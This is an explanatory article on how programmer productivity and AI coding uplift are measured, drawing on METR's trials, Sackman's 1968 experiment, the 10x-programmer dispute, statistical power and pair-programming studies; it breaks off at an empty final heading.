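# What past disputes over measuring programmer productivity teach studies of AI coding uplift

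## What a study of programmer productivity tries to estimate

Programmer productivity is the amount of software work people complete for the effort they put in. Researchers have tried to measure it since the 1960s, mostly to learn which tools and working conditions help. A 1966 experiment compared programmers who debugged at a terminal with programmers who submitted their programs and waited two hours for the results. Since 2022 much of this research has focused on AI coding tools, which write or change code in response to what a programmer types. Researchers want to estimate the tools' causal effect, which is how much more or less people achieve with them than they would have without them.

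### Output over input

*A Structured Review of Productivity Factors in Software Development* (Wagner and Ruhe, 2008) gives the most general definition of productivity as output divided by input. The traditional measures in software are lines of code per hour and function points per hour. Function points are a weighted count of what a program does, such as the inputs it accepts and the files it reads. *Understanding Software Productivity* (Scacchi, 1995) explains that such a ratio can support a claim like "twice as productive" only if everyone counts the same kinds of output and input. Both are hard to count consistently in software.

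Lines of code are a poor measure of output, because one programmer may solve a problem in 40 lines and another in 400, and the longer program is not worth ten times as much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that AI tools can make output harder to measure, either by making code wordier without making it do more or by leading people to split one piece of work into several smaller ones. Scacchi, who reviewed a dozen large industrial studies, concluded that the choice of measure can make a modest change of technology look like a 300% improvement over five years and a major change look like almost none.

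Researchers measuring input have to decide which hours count. Scacchi criticised a classic IBM study for dividing lines of code by staff time over the whole project, which left nobody able to tell how much of that time went into writing code. Wagner and Ruhe cite a finding that a typical developer spends 21.1% of working time in meetings and talks, 9.6% on presentations and project organisation, and 6% on independent study. If those figures held, a tool that halved the time spent on everything else would shorten the week by only about 32%. The newest AI tools make hours even harder to count. In an update on its trials, METR (2026) reported that some developers found it hard to state how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something unrelated while the AI ran.

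Many researchers avoid part of the problem by fixing the task and measuring only the time it takes. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 14 studies of productivity. Nine measured completion time, four counted commits (saved changes to the code) and one counted lines of code. Even when the task is fixed, people may finish it to different standards. Some of METR's participants said that their code, tests or documentation differed depending on whether they had used AI.

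### Uplift and the comparison nobody can observe

Uplift is how much an AI tool changes what people achieve, compared with the same people doing the same work without it. Uplift can be zero or negative, but the word suggests improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect". The definition also holds the work constant, but people may choose different work when they have an AI tool. A researcher may, for example, build an elaborate data dashboard that would have taken days by hand and that the project hardly needed. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of technical workers, therefore separates speed uplift, how much faster a given set of tasks gets done, from value uplift, how much more valuable a person's total work becomes when they can choose different tasks.

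The comparison in the definition includes an outcome that did not happen. If a developer repairs a fault in 90 minutes with an AI tool, nobody can find out how long she would have needed without it. Asking her to repair it again does not help, because she now knows the answer. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference*, a section of a textbook by Stef van Buuren, credits the idea to Donald Rubin and to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Its example is a patient who has the standard treatment and lives four more years. Her doctors will never see that she would have lived only one more year with the new surgery. At least half of the information needed to calculate an individual's effect is always missing, so every study needs a substitute for it.

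A randomized trial uses chance to decide which people or tasks get the tool. Researchers use the group without the tool to estimate what would have happened to the other group without it. Because chance is unrelated to skill, motivation or task difficulty, the two groups become more alike in everything except the tool as they grow, including in qualities that nobody recorded. In a within-developer design, each developer does some randomly chosen tasks with the tool and the rest without it, so differences between developers, such as how fast they work, cancel out.

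A trial directly measures the effect of assigning people to work with or without AI. This can differ from the effect of using AI, because some people who are allowed to use it don't, and some who aren't allowed to use it do. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to report both the effect of being assigned the tool, which suits an employer deciding whether to offer it to everyone, and the effect on people who complied with their assignment. It also advises them to state exactly what "without AI" means. In the METR trial, developers working without AI could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI.

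In an observational study, researchers do not assign the tool at random. They compare people who chose to use it with people who did not, or the same people before and after. Both comparisons are vulnerable to confounders, which are differences other than the tool that affect the result. For instance, programmers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, when they would have written more code anyway. In a comparison over time, Allan Albrecht of IBM reported that productivity in function points tripled over five years across 24 projects. Scacchi replied that the projects had also changed programming languages and methods in those years, and that Albrecht had not explained the weights in his formula. Scacchi added that Albrecht managed the department and had told its supervisors to collect the figures, which gave them some reason to raise the count. Researchers cannot tell afterwards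 how much each of these contributed to the tripling.

Careful observational studies look for a comparison group that better approximates how adopters would have worked without AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched each adopter of an AI tool on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with a similarly active user from the same calendar week one year earlier. It used the earlier year because many apparent non-users today use AI privately. It also ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI, where a large effect would have indicated a flaw in the method.

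Researchers disagree about whether such checks are enough. Demirer and colleagues draw causal conclusions from their data, whereas *Principles and Guidelines* holds that observational studies typically support descriptive claims at most. The strict view is right that no matching procedure can balance differences nobody recorded, but relying on trials limits scale and range. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers, while METR's 2025 trial had 16. Trials can also go wrong. If people in the no-AI group quietly use AI, the comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If the developers keenest on AI refuse to enrol, the comparison is still fair, but its results may not apply to them.

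### Time ratios, speeds and logarithms

A study that times tasks usually yields a time ratio, the time taken with the tool divided by the time taken without it. Becker and colleagues subtract 1 from this ratio and report the percentage change. In their trial, experienced developers took 19% more time when they could use AI, a ratio of 1.19. In METR's later trial, ten of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time, a ratio of 0.82. Speed is the reciprocal of time, so the percentage change in speed differs from the percentage change in time.

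| Change in time | Time ratio | Speed compared with no tool |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more | 1.19 | 0.84 times |
| 18% less | 0.82 | 1.22 times |
| 50% less | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 90% less | 0.10 | 10 times |

Time can fall by at most 100%, but speed can rise without limit. People use "speedup" for both, so a "50% speedup" may mean that a task takes half the time, which is twice the speed, or that it is done at 1.5 times the speed, which takes a third less time. Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote that their own use of the word for a change in time is a mild abuse of language.

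Averaging ratios across tasks can also give contradictory results. Suppose AI halves the time for one task and doubles it for another. The time ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so AI looks like it increases time by 25%. The speed ratios are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so AI looks like it increases speed by 25%. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this contradiction. The natural logarithms of 0.5 and 2 are −0.69 and +0.69, so the average is zero for both time and speed.

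A second reason to use logarithms is that work times are skewed to the right, with most tasks clustered at the short end and a few taking very long. For *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) collected 1,491 work times from 614 people and found a long right tail in every kind of task except code review. The tail arises because a task can take arbitrarily long but cannot take less than no time. A single slow task can therefore dominate an average. If nine tasks take an hour each and a tenth takes eleven hours, the ordinary average is two hours. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 1.27 hours.

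Becker and colleagues put this into practice with a regression, a formula fitted to all the tasks at once:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. The constant α sets the baseline, δ measures how closely actual times follow forecasts, and ε is the remaining scatter. The number of interest is β, because e^β is the time ratio. A β of 0.174 gives a ratio of 1.19.

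The forecast matters because random assignment does not balance small groups perfectly. Tasks in the AI group had an average forecast of 116 minutes, against 106 in the other group. The ratio of average times was 1.34 before adjusting for difficulty and 1.19 after. Converting β to a ratio of average times assumes that the unexplained variation is the same with and without AI. If AI made some tasks very quick and let others drag on, the average could change by a different factor.

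### What a confidence interval adds

A different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different ratio. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval with a procedure that would produce a range containing the true value about 95% of the time over many repetitions of the study. This does not mean that any one published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Misreadings are common enough that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) compiled a guide to them, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

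Becker and colleagues calculate the interval on the logarithmic scale, as β plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and then convert both ends back. In their trial the standard error was about 0.08, which gives a range from 2% to 39% more time. For the later estimate of 18% less time, METR's interval runs from 38% less to 9% more, or from about 1.61 times the speed down to 0.92 times. This range includes no change, but it does not show that AI had no effect, because the data fit a cut of one third in working time about as well as they fit no change.

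A confidence interval accounts only for chance. METR considers the later estimate unreliable because many developers who expected a lot from AI declined to take part or withheld tasks, and the calculation does not correct for this.

### Three generations of AI coding tools

A study of AI coding uplift estimates the effect of a particular kind of tool, and these tools have changed quickly. Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations. Autocomplete, which spread after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. Agents that work alongside the developer arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, then watches and approves changes as the agent edits several files, runs the code and corrects its own errors. Agents that work alone followed later in 2025. They take on a whole task and return a pull request, a set of changes submitted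 for review. The two kinds of agent overlap, since products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

### Who uses the answers

Employers use estimates of uplift to decide what to buy and what to expect of their staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company whose technology chief emailed the research and development staff in June 2025 with the goal of doubling engineering productivity in twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. Economists want to know whether gains on single tasks, which Demirer and colleagues put at 15–50% in most earlier studies, carry through to finished products and the wider economy. People who judge the risks of AI need the estimates because AI that speeds up programmers may also speed up the development of more capable AI. METR (2026) has modelled how much a given coding speedup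 would raise a researcher's total output, which depends on how far extra code can make up for shortages of other inputs. Safety bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also use uplift studies to assess how far AI could help malicious people carry out harmful tasks. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that overestimating what AI can do encourages hasty deployment, and that underestimating it leads to complacency and too little investment in safety.

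## Differences between programmers and the size of a study

In the mid-1960s most programmers handed their programs to a computer centre and waited for the results, which was called batch processing. Under a newer arrangement, time-sharing, several people used one computer at once from teletype terminals, and each could run a program, see what had gone wrong and try again straight away. Time-sharing cost more. Its advocates argued that it saved enough of the programmers' time to pay for itself, while its critics thought that programmers with a computer always at hand would grow lazy. Managers had to choose between the two with hardly any experimental evidence.

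Sackman, Erikson and Grant, in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), reported two trials they ran at the System Development Corporation. The larger trial became famous for a side result, that the slowest programmer took 28 times as long as the fastest. Much of that ratio came from how they calculated it, but programmers do differ a great deal, and those differences are a large part of why small studies of programming tools give unreliable answers.

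### Twelve programmers and two problems

In the larger trial, twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs. One, Algebra, had to read equations typed at a terminal and calculate the value of a variable. The other, Maze, had to find the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. The researchers randomly divided the programmers into two groups of six. One group debugged Algebra at the terminal and Maze in batch conditions, and the other group did the reverse. This within-developer design produced 24 measurements from 12 people.

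The company's computer normally ran as a time-sharing system, so the researchers had to simulate batch processing. A programmer wrote out instructions for a run, gave them to a member of staff and received the output two hours later. This delay was a compromise, much shorter than the wait at most real computer centres, but most participants still complained about it. Everybody wrote the first version of each program away from the computer, so only the debugging differed between conditions. The researchers timed debugging from when a program compiled without serious errors until it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly, and they included the two-hour waits.

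Programmers at the terminal debugged between 50% and 300% faster, depending on the problem, and used more computer time. Whether the difference in speed was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would easily produce, depended on the analysis. It was not significant in the raw times. It reached the 10% level when Sackman and colleagues took square roots, which makes very long times count for less, and the 2.5% level when they also adjusted for how long each person had taken to write the code. Like the forecasts in METR's trial, this adjustment removed part of the difference between people, which made the difference between conditions easier to see. But trying three analyses makes it more likely that one will be significant by luck, and many researchers now choose the analysis before they see the data.

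The size of the effect also depended on the batch delay, which the researchers had chosen. Sackman and colleagues thought their data suggested that the terminal's advantage might disappear as this delay approached zero. Their smaller trial, with nine trainees, suggested otherwise. Trainees without interactive access had to leave the terminal after every run and usually waited only minutes to get back on, but they lost more time than the waiting could explain. With nine people, the difference in debugging hours was significant only at the 13% level.

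### From 28:1 to 5:1

Sackman and colleagues also listed the worst and best result on each measure. One programmer took 170 hours to debug the Algebra program and another took 6, a ratio of 28:1. The ratio was 26:1 for debugging Maze and 5:1 or 6:1 for the size of the finished programs. They thought these differences might be their most important practical finding, and recommended finding better ways to detect poor performers, which they expected to save a great deal of money.

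Few readers could check the number. Prechelt points out that the full raw data appeared in a little-known journal in 1967, whereas the widely read 1968 article printed only a summary. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Three books discuss three small data sets* (2019), the same issue of the journal carried a critique of the wide uncertainty in the 1967 article's measurements. Dickey, in *Programmer Variability* (1981), traced how the ratio spread. A panellist mentioned it at a NATO conference on software engineering in October 1968, the trade press picked it up from there, and textbooks copied it. Fred Brooks passed on a version of it in *The Mythical Man-Month*, probably the best-known book on managing software projects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The "10x engineer"* quotes him as putting the average ratio of best to worst at about 10:1.

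Dickey went back to the raw data and found that the two programmers behind the 28:1 ratio had worked under different conditions. The one who took 170 hours had written the program in machine language, the computer's own low-level instructions, and debugged it in batch. The one who took 6 hours had used a high-level language, in which one line can do the work of many machine instructions, and debugged at the terminal. The ratio therefore included the effects of both the language and time-sharing, the tool under test. After Dickey also allowed for how well people already knew the time-sharing system, only a range of 5:1 was left to attribute to the programmers. Among the eight programmers he considered comparable, time-sharing was 2.53 times faster than batch, mostly because of the two-hour wait in batch. On these figures, the tool's effect was about half as large as the largest difference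 between programmers, so it was not small by comparison.

Prechelt corrected the ratio in steps. Within a single condition, the slowest person took 14 times as long as the fastest. Without the three programmers who had used machine language, the ratio fell to 9.5:1. He conceded that the choice of language could count as part of the difference between individuals, but doubted that most programmers would call it the same task in both languages. He then replaced the slowest and fastest people with more typical ones. He compared the median time of the slower half with that of the faster half, and did the same for the slowest and fastest quarters.

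| Comparison for debugging Algebra | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Slowest and fastest person, both conditions together | 28:1 |
| Slowest and fastest person within one condition | 14:1 |
| The same, without users of machine language | 9.5:1 |
| Medians of the slowest and fastest quarters, within one condition | 5.8:1 |
| Medians of the slower and faster halves, within one condition | 3.3:1 |

*Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (Jørgensen, 2023) cites another reanalysis, which grouped people who had solved the same task in the same environment. In groups of four or five, the slowest person took, on average, about four times as long as the fastest.

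### Why the ratio grows with the number of people

Even a correctly calculated ratio of slowest to fastest is hard to interpret, because it depends on how many people took part. Adding a person to a study can make the slowest time longer or the fastest time shorter, so the ratio can rise but never fall. A larger study of the same population will therefore tend to produce a larger ratio.

The growth is easy to calculate under two assumptions. One is that work times are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal curve. The other is that the standard deviation of the times, a measure of their spread, is half their mean. Prechelt found about that spread in a typical experiment. The ratio of slowest to fastest would then typically be:

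| People measured | Slowest to fastest |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3:1 |
| 12 | 4.7:1 |
| 100 | 11:1 |
| 500 | 18:1 |

Nothing about the programmers changes from one row to the next. A researcher can get a tenfold difference between the best and worst programmers by testing about a hundred people. The best of them would typically be only about 3.3 times as fast as the median. This matters because people often use "10x" to compare the best programmers with the average, while the original ratios compared them with the worst.

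Comparing the slower half of programmers with the faster half avoids the problem. Recruiting more people makes the estimates of the typical fast and typical slow programmer more precise without widening the gap between them. Prechelt made this comparison with the data described earlier, from 614 people working on 61 tasks. The slower half usually took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Differences of more than tenfold between individuals were rare except when people wrote whole programs. The log-normal curve used above fits these findings well, giving ratios of 1.9:1 for halves and 3:1 for quarters.

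Prechelt warned that his collection might understate the variation in industry, because most of his subjects were computer science students with similar training. Jørgensen's results suggest that any understatement is modest. He analysed 21 tasks that developers, mostly professionals, had solved individually, and found that the more productive half got 2.44 times as much done per hour, on average, as the other half. The log-normal curve fit best for ten of the tasks, and a fairly similar curve with a long upper tail fit best for ten others.

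The measured gap between programmers can depend heavily on who is compared. Greg Wilson, a software researcher who runs the website Third Bit, gives an example from a data set that Prechelt analysed. The best programmer in it looks 105 times as productive as the worst. Among people who used the same programming language, the ratio drops to 17:1, which still compares only the best with the worst.

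### The dispute over the "10x programmer"

Prechelt's report did little to stop people repeating that the best programmers are ten times as good as the worst. Steve McConnell, who wrote the programming handbook *Code Complete*, defended the claim in *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, a 2008 post on the blog of his company, Construx. He acknowledged that Sackman and colleagues had mixed programming languages, but maintained that their data still contained more than a tenfold difference after accounting for the flaws. He also listed eight later publications that he said had confirmed the general finding. The post later became a chapter of *Making Software*, a collection on the evidence behind software practices.

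Bossavit (2010), in *Fact and folklore in software engineering*, reviewed McConnell's list and argued that it made an unsupported opinion look scientific. He wrote that some of the publications contained no new measurements and others had weak methods. He also complained that in forty years nobody had turned the supposed fact into anything usable, such as a reliable way to hire the better programmers. He did not deny that programmers might differ tenfold, but he argued that nobody had demonstrated it and that researchers had not agreed on what productivity meant.

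McConnell replied in *Origins of 10X* by pointing to the figures that Bossavit had missed in each publication. For example, a 1981 article by Bill Curtis concluded that talk of order-of-magnitude differences seemed justified. A 1987 article by David Card reported productivity between 0.9 and 7.9 on large projects and between 0.5 and 10.8 on small ones, ratios of 8.8 and 21.6. McConnell admitted that one of his references was the wrong one, but he considered the research as a whole "conclusive" and knew of no study that contradicted it. Third Bit's *McConnell Responds to Bossavit* (2011) sided with him and noted that Bossavit had admitted to not reading some of the literature.

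Bossavit has since withdrawn the article in favour of a book, *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. In the sample chapters on Leanpub, he lists ways in which a row of citations can mislead, such as recent papers that only cite older ones. McConnell's own description of his eight publications shows some of these problems. One summarises earlier studies and includes the 28:1 figure that it is supposed to confirm. Two others draw on the same data set. Two more concern a model of project costs in which teams, not individuals, differ by factors of about 4 and 5. McConnell therefore had fewer independent confirmations than the list suggests.

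Most of his figures are also ratios of best to worst, which depend as much on the number of people tested as on how much programmers vary. In the largest study on his list, Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister had 166 professional programmers attempt the same assignment at their normal workplaces. McConnell reports that, among those who finished, the best was 5.6 times as fast as the worst. He adds that about 10% never finished, which in his view makes the difference "essentially infinite". Prechelt calculated from the same study that the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half. Both descriptions are accurate. McConnell's 10% matters to an employer worried about the occasional person who cannot do the job, but a researcher who wants to know how much ordinary programmers vary should use Prechelt's 1.9.

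Programmers therefore do differ a great deal, as McConnell claimed, but Bossavit was right that the evidence for a factor of ten was poor. McConnell was wrong that no study pointed the other way, since Prechelt's had been available for more than a decade. Wilson, who had co-edited *Making Software*, later came to a more moderate view. In Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), he rejected the idea that good programmers are ten times as productive as average ones and called a factor of about four reasonable.

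Guzdial's *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?* raises a further objection that affects both sides, which is that none of the studies McConnell cited controlled for expertise or training. They may therefore have compared people with decades of experience to new recruits. Guzdial also quotes Bossavit's book, which calls the 10x claim "not even wrong". For a study of tools, the size of the differences matters more than their cause, because a trial has to allow for them whether they come from talent or from practice.

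### How much one programmer varies

All of these ratios use the time a person takes on one task as a measure of that person. But a programmer's speed can vary from day to day and from one kind of problem to another. If so, the fastest time in a one-task experiment partly reflects a good day or a problem that suited the person.

William Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested this in *The End to the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2019). For many years the institute had taught a course on planning and quality, mostly to people from industry. Everyone who took it wrote the same ten programs, most of which took two to six hours. Nichols ranked the 494 people who had used C by their speed on each program. He described the results in Changelog's interview *The 10x developer myth*.

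Developers' rankings varied widely from program to program. A developer who ranked about 250th on a typical program was almost as likely to rank 125th or 375th on another, and the very fastest developers sometimes dropped to about 100th. About half of the total variation was between developers, and the other half was between the same developer's results on different programs. Nichols concluded that an average programmer can usually be distinguished from the very best, but only with several results from each, and that good and fairly good programmers are hard to tell apart.

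Jørgensen analysed the same 494 people with a different method and found that 37% of the variation was within individuals. In a separate group of 20 experienced Norwegian professionals, who each made the same five changes to an existing system, he found 36%. He worked with logarithms and separated out the difficulty of each program, which may explain why his share is lower than Nichols's. Some of the variation that both count as within individuals may also be learning, because the course was meant to change how people worked while they wrote the ten programs. Even so, with about a third of the variation within individuals, any ranking based on a single task reflects a substantial amount of luck and circumstance.

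Jørgensen uses his result to correct the spread of productivity. He multiplies the standard deviation, 0.55 of the mean, by the 64% due to lasting differences between people, and gets 0.35. This overcorrects, because the 64% is a share of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Multiplying 0.55 by the square root of 64% gives a spread of about 0.44. Lasting differences between programmers are therefore smaller than one-task studies make them look, but larger than Jørgensen's figure.

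### How many people a trial needs

McConnell argued that differences between programmers can hide the effect of a method. Suppose a researcher compares a group using a new method with a group using the old one. If individuals can differ tenfold in productivity and the new method makes people 50% more productive, the difference between the people in the two groups may be larger than the difference between the methods. He gave the example of Extreme Programming, a set of working practices whose advocates pointed to the productivity of a project at Chrysler. Several of the field's most celebrated programmers had worked on that project, and McConnell thought they would have done well even with punched cards.

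Statistical power puts a number on this problem. It is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, where detecting usually means getting a result that is significant at the 5% level. By convention researchers aim for a power of 80%. For a trial in which each person does one task, either with the tool or without it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

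n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (log R)²

R is the ratio of one group's time to the other's, and σ is the standard deviation of the log times. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation below assumes, as before, that times are log-normal with a standard deviation of half the mean, which makes σ about 0.47.

| Difference in time between groups | People needed in each group |
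|---|---|
| About twofold (R = 2.1) | 6 |
| 50% (R = 1.5) | 22 |
| 14% (R = 1.14) | 204 |

The required number of people is inversely proportional to the square of the logarithm of the effect, so an effect half as large on that scale needs four times as many people. For the smallest groups, the formula slightly understates the difference a study can detect. An exact calculation puts the smallest difference detectable with six people per group closer to 2.3 times.

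The last row of the table uses 14% because researchers should expect an effect of that size. Prechelt compared the average times of the groups in each of his experiments. About a third of the differences exceeded 50% and a tenth exceeded 100%, which seemed implausibly large, and the differences tended to be larger in smaller groups. Luck adding to the real effects would explain this, because a few unusually fast or slow people can shift the average of a small group a long way. When he subtracted an estimate of luck's contribution, the median effect fell to 14%.

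The groups in his collection had 11 people on average. If the true difference is 14%, a trial with 11 people per group has about a 10% chance of detecting it under the assumptions above. With so few people, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 48%, so every significant result overstates the size of the true effect more than threefold. About one in twenty of those results would point in the wrong direction. A reader who sees only the significant results will greatly overestimate the tool's effect.

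Prechelt also estimated the power of the experiments by drawing new samples at random from each experiment's data and counting how often a test gave a significant result. Average power stayed below 40% even in groups of 12 or more. That estimate is probably too high, because it treats the observed differences, including any part due to chance, as the true ones.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *A systematic review of statistical power in software engineering experiments* (Dybå, Kampenes and Sjøberg, 2006) examined 103 papers from the decade to 2002 and found an average power of 36% for medium-sized effects. *Incorrect results in software engineering experiments* (Jørgensen, Dybå and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 150 experiments from 2002 to 2013 and found about twice as many significant results as their power could explain. The likely reasons are that journals prefer significant results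 and that researchers try several analyses and report the one that gave a significant result. Either practice makes exaggerated estimates the most likely to be published.

The same calculation applies to trials of AI coding tools. If a tool cuts working time by 18%, the size of METR's later estimate, a trial that gives the tool to one group and withholds it from another needs about 89 people in each group. A small trial may be enough to detect a larger effect, such as AI halving the time a task takes. But a small trial that reports a large effect is weak evidence that the effect is large. Combining many such trials in a meta-analysis does not solve this problem by itself, because if the published estimates are all too high, their average is too high as well.

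### What a within-developer design gains

A within-developer design, in which each person works in both conditions, needs far fewer people because differences between developers cancel out. If 36% of the variation lies within individuals, as in Jørgensen's data, only that 36% still obscures the effect. Detecting a 14% difference then takes about 74 people who each do one task in each condition, compared with 408 people split into two groups. With twelve people, a researcher could detect a difference of about 1.4 times using this design, compared with 2.1 times using two groups of six.

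These figures assume that the tasks are equally hard, or that researchers can adjust for their difficulty. Sackman and colleagues had two problems of unequal difficulty, so they swapped the conditions between the groups. Among the eight programmers Dickey considered comparable, the group that debugged Algebra at the terminal was 2.12 times slower than the other group, mainly because of one programmer with three years' experience. Chance had not balanced such small groups. The slower group used time-sharing on Algebra, which made it look less useful than it was, and the faster group used it on Maze, which made it look more useful. Because the conditions were swapped, these errors cancel over both problems together, but the result for either problem alone is misleading.

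Within-developer designs fail when the first task changes how people do the second, and they are hard to use with novices learning a skill, such as participants in trials of whether AI helps people do laboratory work in biology. In those cases researchers can measure each person's ability beforehand and adjust for it, but the adjustment is only as good as the measure. Sackman and colleagues gave their programmers a written test of programming knowledge. Scores correlated with trainees' class grades but did not predict how experienced programmers performed. The time people had taken to write the code was a more useful measure.

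If each developer can work in both conditions, it is tempting to recruit a handful of them and collect a great many tasks from each. Extra tasks do average out good and bad days. They cannot reveal how the tool affects people who are not in the study, and tools do not help everyone equally. Suppose that the tool's effect itself varies from one developer to another. The variance of the estimated average effect is then approximately

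ω² / n + 2s² / (nk)

where n is the number of developers, k is the number of tasks each one does in each condition, s is the variation within a developer and ω is the standard deviation of the tool's effect across developers, with everything measured in logarithms. More tasks shrink only the second term. However large k becomes, ω²/n remains.

The table below applies the formula, using the variation within developers assumed above and an illustrative ω of 0.2. With that ω, if the average time ratio were 0.80, about two thirds of developers would have ratios between 0.65 and 0.98. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, again in logarithms.

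| Developers | Tasks per developer | Total tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 640 | 2,560 | 0.101 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 0.061 |
| 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.043 |

Collecting ten times as many tasks from the same four developers barely improves the estimate. Spreading the original 256 tasks over 64 developers more than halves the error. But recruiting 64 people is much harder than asking four to keep going, particularly if the study needs experts, so researchers often end up with the designs in the upper rows of the table.

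It also affects how they should calculate confidence intervals. An analysis that treats all 2,560 tasks as independent leaves out ω²/n and produces an interval that is much too narrow for any claim about developers in general. That interval is valid for a claim about only the four people who took part. Readers of a trial such as METR's in 2025, which had 16 developers, therefore need to know whether an interval describes those 16 or the wider population they came from.

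## How the choice of task shapes the result

A trial samples tasks as well as people. If a researcher times fifty programmers on one program, the confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of programmers but not in the choice of program. In principle, researchers can sample people at random from a list of the population, such as everyone a company employs to write software. Nobody has such a list for programming tasks.

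### Why no list of typical tasks exists

Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, explained part of the difficulty by comparing software with manufacturing. The classic models of how costs fall with practice assume either big batches of cheap units, such as semiconductors, or a run of nearly identical large ones, such as aircraft. Software fits neither pattern, because even if a researcher treats a project as a batch of small units, such as lines of code, the batches vary widely in size and no two projects are the same. Work within a project also ranges from establishing what the customer needs to testing and documentation, and a tool may help a lot with one activity and hardly at all with another.

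The boundaries between tasks are also partly a matter of choice. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues asked developers to break up any job that would take more than two hours, so one large job could become several tasks. The projects' own records did not fully determine these boundaries either, because about half of the tasks in the trial had no formal entry there.

Even with a complete list of tasks, a researcher must decide how to weight them. Suppose a team has 90 small tasks that take an hour each without AI and 10 large ones that take 20 hours each. An AI tool halves the time for the small tasks and adds 20% to the large ones. If the researcher weights every task equally and averages the logarithms of the completion times, tasks take about 45% less time. But the team's total hours fall from 290 to 285, which is less than 2%. An employer planning next year's staffing needs the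 second figure, but a trial that uses short tasks will produce a result closer to the first.

### Pair programming

In pair programming, two people work at one computer, with one typing while the other checks and suggests. It spread around 2000 as part of Extreme Programming. Advocates argued that pairs would finish sooner and make fewer mistakes, so their total working hours would be far less than double those of one programmer working alone.

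Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, tested this on 295 professional Java consultants, whom they hired for a day. Ninety-nine worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs. Everyone made the same four changes to a program that runs a coffee machine, but the program came in two versions. In the simpler version, one central part made most of the decisions. In the more complex version, many small parts shared the decisions and passed messages to each other, a style that some well-known software designers prefer. The slides Arisholm, in *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, used to present the results give these differences between pairs and individuals:

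| Version of the program | Time taken | Person-hours | Share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 20% less | 60% more | 16% lower |
| More complex | 6% more | 112% more | 48% higher |
| Both together | 8% less | 84% more | 7% higher |

The pairs' time savings were statistically significant only on the simpler program, and their gains in correctness only on the more complex one. A study that used just one of the programs would therefore have reported that pairs are faster but no more accurate, or more accurate but no faster, depending on the program. Neither pattern is visible in the combined figures.

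The results also depended on expertise. The gain in correctness on the complex program came mainly from junior consultants. Junior pairs had a 149% higher share of correct solutions than juniors working alone did. The time saved on the simpler program came mainly from intermediate and senior consultants. So a program's difficulty depends on who is working on it. In an earlier experiment with the same two programs, Arisholm had found that only senior developers seemed able to benefit from the version with shared decisions, while novices took longer and made more mistakes. He attributed this to novices following the code step by step, which is harder when the steps are in many places.

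Arisholm and colleagues randomly assigned consultants to a version of the program, but not to working in pairs or alone. The individuals took part in 2001 and 2002, and the pairs in 2004 and 2005. The researchers gave everyone the same preliminary task and adjusted for how long it took, but this may not have removed every difference between the groups. The contrast between the two programs is more reliable than the 84% figure, because a difference between the groups could produce that contrast only if it affected work on one program more than on the other.

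*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå, Arisholm and Sjøberg, 2009) is a meta-analysis of the published experiments. On average, pairs produced slightly better work and finished somewhat sooner, but spent more person-hours. The results varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. There were also signs of publication bias, in which unfavourable results go unpublished, so the true benefits were probably smaller. Pairs finished simple tasks faster but with some loss of quality, and did better work on complex tasks but with considerably more effort. This agrees with the 2007 trial but does not independently confirm it, because the meta-analysis included that trial and three of its four authors had worked on the trial.

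Vanhanen and Lassenius came to a different conclusion about complexity. They randomly formed three teams of pair programmers and two teams of solo programmers, and gave each the same 400-hour project. Task complexity did not affect how much extra effort pairs needed, but the time they had spent pairing did. Pairs needed considerably more effort than solo programmers on the first tasks, and only a little more or less on later ones. Five teams are too few to settle the question of complexity. But if pairs need time to get used to working together, a one-day experiment will understate how well they eventually perform, and Arisholm and colleagues accepted that this might be true of their experiment.

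### Learning to use a new tool

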